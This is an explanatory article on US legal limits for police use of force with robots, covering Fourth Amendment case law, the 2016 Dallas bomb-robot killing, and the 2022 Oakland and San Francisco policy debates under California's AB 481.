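# Use-of-force limits for police robots

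## Police robots and the law on police force

Use-of-force limits for police robots are the rules on when police may use a machine to injure or kill a person and who must approve it. Police in the United States and elsewhere send robots into armed standoffs, building searches and bomb scares, and some departments run them on patrol. Most of these robots carry cameras and no weapons. But in 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot, and other departments have since asked for permission to use robots in a similar way. In *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari found very little American law specific to police ground robots, which left courts to rely on the law they already apply to human officers.

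### What counts as a police robot

There is no settled legal definition of a robot, and some scholars doubt that a good one exists. Isaacs and colleagues borrow law professor Ryan Calo's working definition of a robot as a mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and then acts physically on the world. A police robot is one used by police. This definition covers drones as well as ground robots, but not fixed cameras, which sense but do not act. It does not require the machine to make important decisions for itself, so it includes bomb-disposal robots, the kind used in Dallas, which an operator mostly controls from a panel.

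Bomb-disposal robots, the oldest type of police robot, are squat machines on treads or wheels, usually with an arm. In *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025), the roboticist Robin Murphy says that bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s and adopted them more widely in the early 2000s. The PackBot, a portable model that some larger forces own, can handle a weapon or inspect a suspicious package, and police can talk to a hostage-taker through its audio system. A robot's payload is the equipment it carries, such as a camera, an arm, a gas canister or an explosive charge. The same chassis can be used to look into a room or to kill the person inside it, depending on its payload.

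Four-legged robots are newer. The best known is Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics. It weighs 75 pounds, can climb stairs and open doors, and starts at around $100,000. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed and high-risk calls) in the United States and Canada were using it, according to company figures that Kelly reported. An operator watches live video from its cameras and guides it with a tablet that looks like a video game controller. A Massachusetts trooper who operates one told Kelly that its battery lasts about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone.

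Wheeled patrol robots do more routine work. Knightscope's K5 patrols a fixed area with thermal cameras and software that reads licence plates, and its main purpose is to be seen. Knightscope claims that K5s in Huntington Park, California, cut crime reports by 46 percent. The city's police chief conceded that few arrests could be credited to the robot, and Isaacs and colleagues advise taking the figure "with a large grain of salt".

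Police use drones in everyday work more than any other kind of robot. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have launched them from the roof of their headquarters in response to emergency calls, more than 16,000 of them by 2023. Drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for ground units. On one call, a man was reportedly waving a gun, but the drone operator saw that it was a cigarette lighter and told the officers on their way. An unarmed robot can therefore affect whether police use force by changing what officers believe when they arrive.

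### Who is in control

Police robots also differ in how much they do without a person. In teleoperation, a person directs each action from a distance. Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies used a robot in 2016 to disarm a suspect who refused to leave a barricaded position, and bomb-disposal robots suited to such work are largely teleoperated. Even so, some teleoperated robots will not drive into an obstacle even if the operator steers them towards it, and some take over part of a delicate task such as gripping an object.

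Under supervised autonomy, the robot performs the task while a person watches and can override it. For example, police can buy software that flies a drone along a preset route. The drone is under supervised autonomy if an officer watches the video and can take the controls at any moment. Under executive control, a person sets a goal and the robot works out how to reach it without continuous supervision. A K5 that patrols a car park all night with nobody watching is an example.

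These labels describe tasks better than they describe machines. Isaacs and colleagues point out that one robot may work at several points on the scale, and it could do so within a single call. Suppose a man with a knife has locked himself in a flat. An officer could steer a four-legged robot up the stairs by tablet, then mark a point at the end of the corridor and watch the robot walk there, then leave it to map the empty rooms while everyone attends to the man. A law that sorted robots into autonomous and remote-controlled ones would have trouble classifying this one, so it is more useful to ask who controlled the act that hurt somebody.

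### What the Constitution requires of officers

Courts have derived the limits on police force from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, because the US Constitution has no clause specifically about police violence. All three leading cases began as damages suits under a federal statute, usually called section 1983, that lets people sue officials who have violated their federal rights. Courts therefore judge the force afterwards, often years later, and they apply a standard rather than a rule. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) uses driving to explain the difference. A ban on going over 25 miles an hour is a rule, whereas a ban on driving too fast for the weather is a standard, because somebody has to judge the circumstances. The reasonable person in such standards is not the average person, since average people sometimes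 text while driving.

The law on deadly force starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in October 1974, Memphis officer Elton Hymon answered a report of a break-in, went behind the house, and saw Edward Garner run across the yard to a six-foot fence. Hymon could see Garner's face and hands by flashlight and was "reasonably sure" that he had no weapon. When Garner began to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. A Tennessee statute allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest a person who fled, and the trial court had found the shooting lawful on that basis.

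The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that killing a suspect is a seizure, so it must be reasonable, and a court must weigh the suspect's interest in staying alive against the state's interest in the arrest. "It is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape," Justice White wrote. An officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause (roughly, solid factual grounds) to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

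In *Garner*, the Court treated a change in weapons as a reason to reread a rule on police force. Tennessee had defended its statute by citing the old English rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon, meaning a person suspected of a serious crime. The Court answered that this rule came from a time when nearly every felony carried the death penalty, and when weapons were so crude that officers could kill almost only in a hand-to-hand struggle, at risk to their own lives. Once police carried handguns, in the later nineteenth century, they could kill from a distance, and the same rule had harsher consequences. How far this reasoning about handguns applies to robots is open to argument, but it is at least a precedent for asking whether robots, too, are a reason to reread the rules on force.

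*Graham v. Connor* (1989), which FindLaw reprints, extended the Fourth Amendment test to all force, deadly or not. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice, but saw the queue and hurried out. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's pleas to get him some sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. Graham, who had done nothing wrong in the shop, suffered a broken foot, cuts, a bruised forehead and an injured shoulder. The lower courts had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted maliciously. The Supreme Court dropped that question and held that the force must be objectively reasonable, meaning that a reasonable officer in the same circumstances could have used it, whatever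 the actual officer's motives were.

*Graham* lists three factors, which the Department of Justice quotes in its own policy on force: how severe the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect was resisting arrest or trying to flee. Judges must take the view of an officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for the "split-second judgments" that police often make in tense and uncertain conditions. The ban on hindsight can help either the officer or the suspect. *Part II*, a text from the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC), gives an example in which Connor learns the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record. The record could not have justified the force, because Connor did not know about it at the time.

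*Graham* left room for disagreement about how much of an encounter courts should consider. Some lower courts looked only at the instant when the officer perceived the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment* (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes in 2016 over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and, with his head above the roof and no view inside, fired twice, killing Barnes. The lower courts held that they could consider only the two seconds between the jump and the first shot, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. The appeals judge who wrote that decision added a separate opinion objecting to the rule that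 bound him. He wrote that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered more of the encounter.

All nine justices rejected the two-second rule. Justice Kagan wrote that courts must assess the totality of the circumstances, and that this inquiry "has no time limit". The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events may show why an ambiguous movement looked threatening, or why it should have looked harmless. She gave an example that favours the police, an earlier case in which a driver whose car had nearly stopped was still a danger because he had just led officers on a chase of more than five minutes, at speeds that sometimes passed 100 miles an hour. The Court did not decide whether Felix had acted lawfully, or what follows when an officer helps to create the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping on the car.

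Both points matter for police robots. A standoff can last for hours before anyone uses force, and a court must now consider any relevant events in that time, including the warnings, the negotiations and presumably the decision to send in a robot. The question that the Court left open may matter even more in a standoff, where police choose much of the timing and the tactics. Justice Kavanaugh's concurring opinion, which three other justices joined, shows how much weight the law can give to the danger an officer faces. Kavanaugh considers an officer's options when a driver flees (let the car go, chase it, shoot at the tyres or jump on) and finds serious risk in each.

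### Deadly and less-lethal force

The Constitution sets minimum limits on police force, and departments often set stricter ones. Under the Department of Justice's policy, federal officers may use deadly force only if they reasonably believe that the person poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may never use it solely to stop someone from escaping, which *Garner* would sometimes allow. The policy creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so violating it is not necessarily illegal.

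Even the definition of deadly force varies between agencies. The Department of the Interior defines it as force that carries a "substantial risk" of death or serious bodily injury, while the New Mexico Department of Public Safety's *Use of Force* policy defines it as force "likely" to cause death or great bodily harm. A weapon that killed one person in five would surely carry a substantial risk, but one could argue that it was not likely to kill. The Interior Department's wording is safer for judging an unfamiliar device on a robot, because nobody has to show that death was the probable result.

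Less-lethal force aims to incapacitate without killing. The common kinds are tear gas, stun guns and impact rounds such as beanbags or rubber bullets. All of them can kill, because they work by hurting or disabling the body and the officer cannot fully control the effects. An impact round meant for the thigh can strike the head. A stun gun locks the muscles, so a person standing on a staircase falls without being able to break the fall. Gas that is only painful outdoors can build up around someone with asthma in a closed room, which is where police tend to send robots. The Interior Department's definition classifies force by its risk beforehand, so a death that nobody had reason to expect does not make the force deadly force. Under that definition, a launcher that is less-lethal when aimed at the legs can be deadly force when aimed at the face.

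Isaacs and colleagues observe that this law gives officers much of their latitude because they are in danger and must decide quickly. An officer who operates a robot from a safe distance is not in that danger and may also have more time.

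## Dallas, 2016: a killing with a bomb-disposal robot

In the early hours of 8 July 2016, Dallas police drove a bomb-disposal robot up to the gunman Micah Johnson and detonated the explosive it was carrying, killing him. Johnson had shot five officers dead the evening before. As far as anyone knows, American police had never before deliberately killed a person with a robot.

### The ambush and the standoff

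On the evening of 7 July, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest against the police killings of two black men, Alton Sterling and Philando Castile, earlier that week. About a hundred officers were on duty. *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018) reports that they wore no riot gear and that some posed for pictures with the marchers. Police1's *Timeline* puts the first shots at about 8:57 p.m. Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran in body armour, got out of his car beside El Centro College and opened fire with a rifle. He killed Lorne Ahrens, Michael Krol and Patricio Zamarripa almost at once, then shot a transit officer, Brent Thompson, from behind. Once inside the college, he killed Sergeant Michael Smith from a second-floor window. He wounded nine other officers and two civilians.

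Campus police had wounded Johnson, and officers followed his blood up a stairwell. By about 9:15 p.m. they had cornered him round a bend in a narrow hallway. The fullest account of what followed comes from the Dallas television station WFAA, which interviewed the officers and spent years getting the body-camera video released. Johnson's rifle rounds went through the plasterboard walls, and the officers had little solid cover. "We were in a bad spot," said Matt Banes, a member of the tactical team. The two sides exchanged more than 200 rounds during the standoff.

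Crisis negotiator Larry Gordon talked to Johnson from the hallway, about 30 feet away, although negotiators normally work by phone from a safe room. He told Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* that he kept moving as he talked so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. Johnson falsely claimed to have planted bombs and dared the officers to come down the hallway. When Gordon offered him a chance to speak to television crews, Johnson replied that he had "said enough with this rifle".

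Police chief David Brown said publicly that the negotiation lasted two hours. Gordon remembers four, which fits the timeline better. He says he was still asking Johnson questions while his colleagues moved the robot into position, so the police used the conversation as cover for the robot.

### The decision and the detonation

Brown had told the tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more officers in the line of fire. The team considered a .50-calibre rifle, which Dallas police had used the year before against a man in an armoured vehicle, but judged it too dangerous inside the college. Dropping through the ceiling or down the outside of the building would have exposed the officers. They ruled out waiting because Johnson might charge them. Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt and others then suggested putting explosives on a robot. "They improvised this whole idea in about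 15, 20 minutes," Brown said in CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). Brown gave the final approval. The trade publication ExecutiveGov relayed a report that police also discussed the plan with an elected official before the detonation.

Police said the charge was about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, with detonating cord, and identified the robot as a Remotec F-5, according to a statement carried in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). The model was probably wrong. Atherton's *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?* reported that police soon confirmed a different one, the Remotec Andros Mark V-A1. The F-5 still appears in some of the legal literature. The Mark V-A1 weighs 790 pounds. Brown said the department bought it in 2008 for $151,000, according to the Associated Press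 (2016). MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* says instead that it came through a federal programme that passes surplus military equipment to police, and arrived in May 2016, a date taken from screenshots of social media posts. Brown's account is more specific, giving a year and a price.

Police told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone, but it carried the C-4, which the team had steadied with a book from the college library. Borchardt drove it down the hallway by remote control and watched through its camera. He saw Johnson crouching with his rifle up and then, as the robot came closer, almost lying down in front of it. Borchardt thinks Johnson expected officers to rush in behind the robot. He pressed the detonator twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pressed a backup detonator and the charge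 exploded, at about 1:28 a.m. according to Police1's timeline. VOA logged confirmation of the death at 3:06 a.m.

According to some early reports, the robot set the charge against a wall, with Johnson out of sight on the other side. Borchardt's account is better evidence because he was at the controls, and it means that somebody was watching Johnson when the charge went off.

The robot was remotely operated throughout. It carried the explosive along a corridor and sent back pictures, while people chose the target, the weapon, the lie about the phone and the moment to detonate. Wanebo therefore treats the robot as an extension of the officer who controlled it. Justia's legal column *What's the Matter With "Bomb Robots"?* (2016) goes further and calls a bullet a kind of bomb robot. Officers had to send the robot and then separately decide to set off the explosive, so if anything they had one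 more chance to change their minds than with a bullet, which needs only one human act.

### No rule beforehand, no charges afterwards

Dallas police had no written rule for what they did. Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It* reports that the department, responding to a public records request, said it had found no guidance on using bomb-carrying robots against suspects. Its use-of-force policy had three pages on pepper spray and pepper balls and four on stun guns. The robot training material that MuckRock obtained was a seven-slide presentation from 2003 that did not mention arming the machine. The department's general rules on deadly force presumably still applied, and the Constitution certainly did. But nobody had worked out in advance who could approve a bomb, how large it could be or what officers had to try first. Charles Key, a retired Baltimore police lieutenant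 who thought the decision correct, told Gawker that other departments' future protocols would probably amount to "see Dallas".

Brown said on the first morning that officers had "no other option". A few days later he said that the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma" for him and that he would do it again. His main argument was that Johnson might attack again. As the talks dragged on, Brown feared that Johnson "would charge us and take out many more", according to Police Magazine.

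On 31 January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to indict any of the officers. Prosecutors there take every police shooting to a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, so the referral did not mean that they suspected a crime. A grand jury decides only whether to bring criminal charges and does not publish an opinion, so its decision offers no guidance on when a robot may kill. The authorities also withheld the ballistics reports and the negotiation transcripts, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). Those documents would have helped most in judging whether the killing was necessary.

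### Was it reasonable force?

Two of the three *Graham* factors are easy to apply: Johnson had committed an extremely severe crime, and he was resisting arrest with a rifle. The remaining factor is whether he posed an immediate threat. *Garner* allows deadly force against a dangerous suspect who would otherwise escape, but Johnson was cornered, so it fits the case only loosely.

Most of the experts reporters called that week saw little difficulty. "No court would find a legal problem here," said Ryan Calo, the robotics scholar whose definition of a robot appears in the first section, in Stanford CIS's *‘Bomb Robot’ Takes Down Dallas Gunman, but Raises Enforcement Questions*. He argued that officers facing an ongoing lethal danger have no duty to put themselves at risk.

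Wanebo, then a law student at UCLA, discussed the question at much greater length. He argues that *Graham* and *Garner* assume that officers decide in a split second and that they stand fairly close to the suspect, in plain view. Neither assumption held in Dallas. He proposes a stricter "Dallas test" for any case in which officers have time to think, with or without a robot. It adds four questions to *Graham*: how long the officers had, whether there were workable non-lethal alternatives and the officers considered them, whether the situation was static or changing, and whether the suspect actually posed an imminent threat or was merely in a position to pose one. Under this test, Wanebo finds the Dallas killing reckless but still reasonable, and therefore constitutional, which lends some support to the police case because the test is stricter than existing law.

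The ruse about the phone deserves more attention than it has had. *Garner* requires a warning where feasible. Officers had told Johnson hours earlier to drop his weapon and that this was not going to end well. A court might accept that as enough, since a man who knew a bomb was coming could have shot at the robot or rushed the hallway. The trick could still do harm in later standoffs, because anyone who remembers Dallas has a reason not to pick up a phone that a robot brings. Police often use robots to deliver phones to people who have barricaded themselves in, so that nobody gets hurt.

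### The comparison with a sniper

Calo also compared the robot to a human sniper, in remarks that Stanford CIS collected. The Justia column turns the comparison into a legal argument that killing Johnson with a robot was reasonable if shooting him was, and that using a robot did not itself make the killing unreasonable. Ezekiel Edwards of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which would not be expected to side with the police here, similarly told Gawker that once officers may lawfully kill, it would make no sense to insist that they do it in person and at greater risk.

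This seems right as an argument about method, but it does not show that the police were entitled to kill Johnson at 1:28 a.m. The comparison also leaves out how they came to that point. A sniper needs a line of sight, and nobody had a safe shot at Johnson, so without the robot the police would have had to keep talking, pull back or accept more risk. Hot Air's *The advent of police killer robots* (2016) quotes Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, on a hypothetical suspect who has been shooting but has stopped for now, while every officer is safely behind cover. Police would probably not start a gun battle with him. Stoughton asks whether commanders would be quicker to send a robot, and whether the current rules would really justify it.

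How close was Dallas to that hypothetical? The Justia column, written within a week, noted that nobody outside the police yet knew, among other things, who had fired first when the talks broke down or whether the officers were in the line of fire as they negotiated. On the second question, later video and interviews show that they were, with bullets coming through the walls. But officers told WFAA that they did not wait because Johnson *could* have charged them, which is very nearly Wanebo's description of a man in a position to pose a threat. They might also have reduced the danger by moving back, but Johnson had already killed one man by finding a window, and a retreat could have let him reach another window. Gordon, who had more reason than anybody to believe in talking, still thinks the decision was right, because he could hear in Johnson's voice that he would not give up.

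Johnson's talk of bombs also mattered to whether the danger was immediate. The Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas, ‘Killer Robots’* (2023) recounts how Joe Pappalardo, then the paper's editor, responded in 2016 to those who wanted the police to wait. He argued that after a bomb threat it is hard to claim that nobody was in immediate danger. Police found no planted bombs, though they did find bomb-making materials at Johnson's home. Under the ban on hindsight, neither finding matters, because the officers are judged on what they had reason to believe that night.

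The police case is weakest on why the team did not use tear gas. Robots had delivered it before Dallas, as the Congressional Research Service analyst Nathan James noted that month in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2016), and the manufacturer sold a gas dispenser mount for this robot. CNN could not establish whether Dallas owned one. WFAA's account of the options the team rejected does not mention gas. There may have been good reasons against using it, since gas would have drifted towards officers 30 feet away and might have provoked the charge that they feared. But no public account shows that the team weighed these reasons, and Wanebo's test is whether officers considered the alternatives.

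### What a blast does

Philosopher Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, objected to the explosive more than to the robot, because police rarely use bombs. Atherton likewise considered the bomb, not the robot, the biggest danger. Explosives specialist Matt Barnett set off a pound of C-4 against a wall in open country for CNN. The blast turned part of the wall to dust, and people felt it more than a football field away. Such a charge kills with flying fragments and a pressure wave that bursts blood vessels, and it does more harm in an enclosed space.

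A marksman can wound, or can hold the second shot if the target drops his gun. A pound of C-4 detonated a few feet from a man kills him, so police can't arrest or treat him afterward. The blast also spreads in every direction, which matters in a building with walls that a rifle bullet can pass through. The Dallas blast killed only Johnson, and the Justia column fairly counts that in the department's favour. But the detonator failed twice when pressed, and if the backup had failed too, an armed man would have had a pound of explosive within reach, a hazard that rifles don't pose. These objections to bombs would apply equally if an officer had thrown the charge by hand, so a policy that restricted only robots would not address them.

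### Joh's warning, and the years since

Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) is probably the best-known academic response. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, accepts that the Dallas robot made no decisions but is more concerned with what comes after it. She argues that a machine feels none of the fear that leads courts to defer to officers, so perhaps the law should allow it less room for error. She also expects police to adopt robots as they adopted body cameras, with each department buying them first and writing its own rules later. She would prefer uniform national rules, but the federal government cannot simply impose policies on local police, so she suggests that it fund robots only for departments that prohibit them from using deadly force unless specific guidelines are already in place.

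Dallas fits her second worry almost perfectly because, by Brown's account, the department owned the robot for eight years without a rule on arming it. It fits her first worry less well. Gordon was within rifle range until the end and has said how afraid he was, so the people who carried out the killing still had something to fear. In a clearer case of remote force, every officer would be out of range, and the argument for deference would be much weaker.

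The ACLU's main fear was overuse. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, warned that police would turn to armed robots more readily as they became cheaper and made killing safer for officers. Edwards pointed to stun guns, which police adopted as an alternative to firearms but then began using on people who were merely disobedient. Calo, who defended the Dallas decision, said the time to get nervous would be when police routinely used robots this way.

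No American police force appears to have killed anyone with a robot since the Dallas killing in 2016. In 2023, Isaacs and colleagues still gave Dallas as their American example of an armed police robot, and the Dallas Observer concluded that year that the feared imitation had largely not happened. The Observer's first explanation is that most bomb squads cannot afford bomb robots. This is not very convincing, since the Pentagon had already given police 479 of them by 2014, C-4 costs about $20 a pound, and the blast only damaged the Dallas robot's arm. Its other explanation, that such standoffs are rare, seems better. Dallas police told the Observer that using a robot to carry a bomb remained an option for them under Texas law, and by then San Francisco had debated a written policy with Dallas as its precedent.

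## San Francisco and Oakland, 2022: votes on robots and deadly force

Six years after the Dallas standoff, police in Oakland and San Francisco asked for written permission to use robots in a similar way. Both departments were writing policies required by a new California law, not responding to a standoff. Oakland police wanted to keep the option of loading a shotgun round into a bomb-disposal attachment on one of their robots, but dropped the idea in October 2022. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, voted on 29 November to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, then voted for a ban on 6 December.

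### What AB 481 requires

California's Assembly Bill 481 requires police to get a governing body's approval before they buy, borrow, seek money for or use what the law calls military equipment. The governing body is normally an elected one, such as a city council. For a sheriff, it is the county's board of supervisors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2024-DLE-13* (2024). David Chiu, then a state legislator and later San Francisco's city attorney, wrote the bill. It passed the Assembly 48 to 25 and the Senate 24 to 11, according to LegiScan's *CA AB481* (2021). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2021. Departments that already owned military equipment had until 1 May 2022 to seek approval to keep using it, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore.

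The law defines military equipment broadly. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) lists its fifteen categories, which include armoured vehicles, tear gas, flash-bang grenades, rubber bullets and firearms of .50 calibre or more. The first category is "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", whether or not they carry a weapon, so even a throwable robot carrying only a camera needs an approved policy. The words "remotely piloted" may not cover a robot that patrols by itself. A 2024 bill would have limited the category to weaponised vehicles, but its author had the first committee hearing cancelled, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2014* (2024). If the narrower definition had applied in 2022, Oakland and San Francisco might not have had to publish rules for their robots, since neither city had armed one.

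A department's policy must state what it owns, how many, what they cost and what it may use them for. It must also set out the legal rules for each use, the training, who checks compliance and how the public can complain. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds that:

- no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe
- the policy will protect the public's welfare, safety and civil rights
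- any purchase is reasonably cost-effective
- past use complied with the policy, or the department has corrected what did not.

Each year the department must publish a report on how it used the equipment and hold a public meeting about it, and the elected body must decide whether to renew its approval.

Police also need fresh approval to use equipment they already own for a new purpose or in a new way. A California department that improvised a robot bomb today, as Dallas police did, would arguably break state law unless its policy already allowed it.

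AB 481 requires police to list their authorised uses in public, but it does not address whether a robot may hurt anyone, and a vague list can still be approved. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that tracks how police carry out the law, told Mission Local (2022) that, as she understood it, most departments had not mentioned robots. Her colleague John Lindsay-Poland said in an Associated Press story in Fortune (2022) that some departments might presume they had implicit permission to use armed robots. In December 2022 the Associated Press knew of only two cities that had discussed lethal robots under the law. The subject came up in Oakland because Tu asked a question.

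### Oakland and the shotgun round

Tu sat on a subcommittee of the Oakland Police Commission, a civilian body that oversees the police department. The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022) describes the subcommittee's online meeting of 21 September. After about two hours on tear gas, grenades and similar equipment, the members discussed robots and an attachment called a percussion-actuated non-electric (PAN) disruptor, a barrel that uses a blank shotgun shell to drive water into a suspected bomb and break it open. When Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz, who represented the department, mentioned that officers take special care to load only blanks, Tu asked whether a live round would fit.

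"Absolutely," said Daza-Quiroz. "And you'd be getting a shotgun round."

Commissioner Jesse Hsieh asked whether the department planned to use one. Daza-Quiroz said no, then started to describe a gunman barricaded in a house that officers could not enter. When Tu asked whether the policy could prohibit live rounds, Daza-Quiroz resisted, "because what if we need it for some situation later on?" Another lieutenant, Joseph Turner, said that the officers in Dallas had surely not expected to deliver a bomb by robot either.

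The Oakland department wanted to keep open the option of firing live rounds from the disruptor on its Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, the model that Dallas police used. It had never tried this, for fear of breaking the $3,000 attachment, so it could not have told the commission how accurately the weapon would shoot. One commissioner remarked that pulling out a rifle would be a lot easier, according to KTVU's *Oakland police no longer considering getting robots armed with shotguns*.

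The department's preferred wording would have allowed an armed robot in "certain catastrophic, high-risk, high-threat, mass casualty events". Tu objected that none of these terms was defined, and when The Intercept asked for a definition, Daza-Quiroz replied that such incidents "can vary in scope and nature". Tu's objection is a good one. The constitutional test of force also depends on open terms such as "immediate threat", but courts have spent decades applying that phrase to actual shootings, while nobody has ever had to decide what counts as a high-threat event.

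On 22 September the full commission voted 7 to 0 to recommend the equipment policy to the city council with modifications, and told the subcommittee to draft them by 13 October, according to the Oakland Police Commission's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2022). The two sides then agreed to ban any offensive use of robots against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Tu thought the police had run out of time rather than changed their minds, because without an approved policy they risked losing the legal right to use their robots at all. When The Intercept published its story on 17 October, Daza-Quiroz was still saying the department would do more research on lethal options. The department then announced that, after discussions with the chief, it "no longer wanted to explore that particular option".

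Public outrage explains only part of this outcome, although several accounts credit it. The ban on live rounds came out of committee meetings that hardly anyone was watching, before the story broke. Publicity probably explains the department's later announcement that it had dropped its plan to ask again.

The Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26* sets out the agreement as rules. It lists the permitted attachments and prohibits all others, which would exclude a bomb like the one in Dallas. The disruptor "shall not be loaded with a live ammunition round", and a second officer must check the barrel and the shells. Officers may not use force with the robot's arm, though they may poke someone with it to get their attention or pull them out of danger. The order still allows the pepper-spray canister, but officers must use the minimum amount needed. A lieutenant or someone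 more senior must authorise each deployment, except in emergencies, when a lower-ranking commander can do so and seek approval afterwards. A footnote limits the order to robots that people control directly, so it has no rules for partly autonomous ones.

### San Francisco's drafts

San Francisco police posted their first draft policy on 16 May 2022. It covered 17 ground robots, 12 of them working, which the department had bought mostly to deal with bombs. The draft did not mention force. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, AFSC argues that the department was quietly leaving itself the option of using force. The omission could also have ruled force out, since AB 481 requires approval for any new manner of use, and San Francisco police had never attacked anyone with a robot.

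Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who chaired the board's Rules Committee, added a sentence to the draft policy: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Mission Local reports that a week later the police struck out his sentence and wrote instead that robots would be "a deadly force option" only when the risk of loss of life to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available to SFPD". Peskin accepted the change, saying the department had made the case that in some scenarios lethal force might be the only option. His committee unanimously recommended the policy on 14 November.

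The police amendment replaced a ban with a permission and also narrowed the rule. Peskin's sentence had covered all force, from pepper spray upwards, but the new one covered only deadly force and left no robot-specific rule on anything milder. The amendment was also badly drafted, because it is hard to see how a risk can outweigh a force option. It did not require officers to try anything else first.

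The supervisors rewrote the policy at their meeting on 29 November. The approved version still required an imminent risk to life. It also required that officers had either tried other kinds of force or de-escalation without stopping the threat, or had evaluated those alternatives and concluded that they would not work. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise the robot. The policy passed by 8 votes to 3, with Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and board president Shamann Walton against.

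Because of the "or" between those two positions, officers could consider gas or negotiation, decide that neither would work, and send the robot without trying either. KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Allowing SFPD to Deploy Robots* reported the condition with an "and", as if officers had to try the alternatives and also conclude that they would fail. Other reports went further, saying that police would have to exhaust every other possibility. The actual rule is close to Wanebo's test and may be all that a rule can require when someone is shooting, but it is much weaker than what the public thought the board had approved.

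The approved wording also set no limit on the size of an explosive charge and did not require a warning.

### The case for the police

Chief William Scott called robots "a last resort option" in the *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), and said the city needed them because "unthinkable mass violence is becoming more commonplace". The department had no armed robots and no plans to fit any with a firearm. It wanted the option to send in a robot with an explosive charge to breach a building, or to incapacitate or disorient a violent or armed person inside. Mayor London Breed supported this and hoped the police would never have to do it.

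The promise about guns was never in the policy's text, which allowed deadly force without naming a weapon. A police spokesperson also told Mission Local that the department had no "specific plan in place" for using lethal force with a robot, because the need would be so rare. That is a weak answer when the law requires rules and training in advance. Improvising was more understandable in Dallas, where the gunman was around the corner, than in San Francisco, which had had since May to prepare.

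The police case is strongest when a gunman is still attacking, officers cannot reach him, and he will kill more people if they wait. The department cited the Las Vegas massacre, in which a man fired on a concert crowd from a hotel window. According to AFSC, questioning made it clear that a lethal robot would not have been a safe or effective response to that attack. AFSC was campaigning against the proposal, but its doubt is reasonable. Bomb-disposal robots are slow and heavy, and operators need time to prepare them. They suit a long standoff with a cornered man better than a massacre in progress, but in a standoff it is harder to argue that killing is the only option left.

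Supervisor Connie Chan gave a different reason for voting yes, saying that state law required the board to approve the use of the equipment. But that law, AB 481, also let the supervisors approve the robots and prohibit deadly force in the same policy, which they did a week later.

### The case against

Opponents' first objection was to the distance a robot puts between an officer and the person being harmed. Tu saw "a really big difference" between hurting somebody in front of you and hurting them through a video screen. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told The Intercept that a button on a remote control makes violence psychologically easier. The ACLU has also warned that an operator sees less through a robot's camera than an officer sees on the spot and may hurt the wrong person. These concerns are plausible, but distance can also reduce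 the use of force, because an officer who is out of danger can wait. Police have killed someone with a robot only once in the United States, so nobody knows which effect is stronger.

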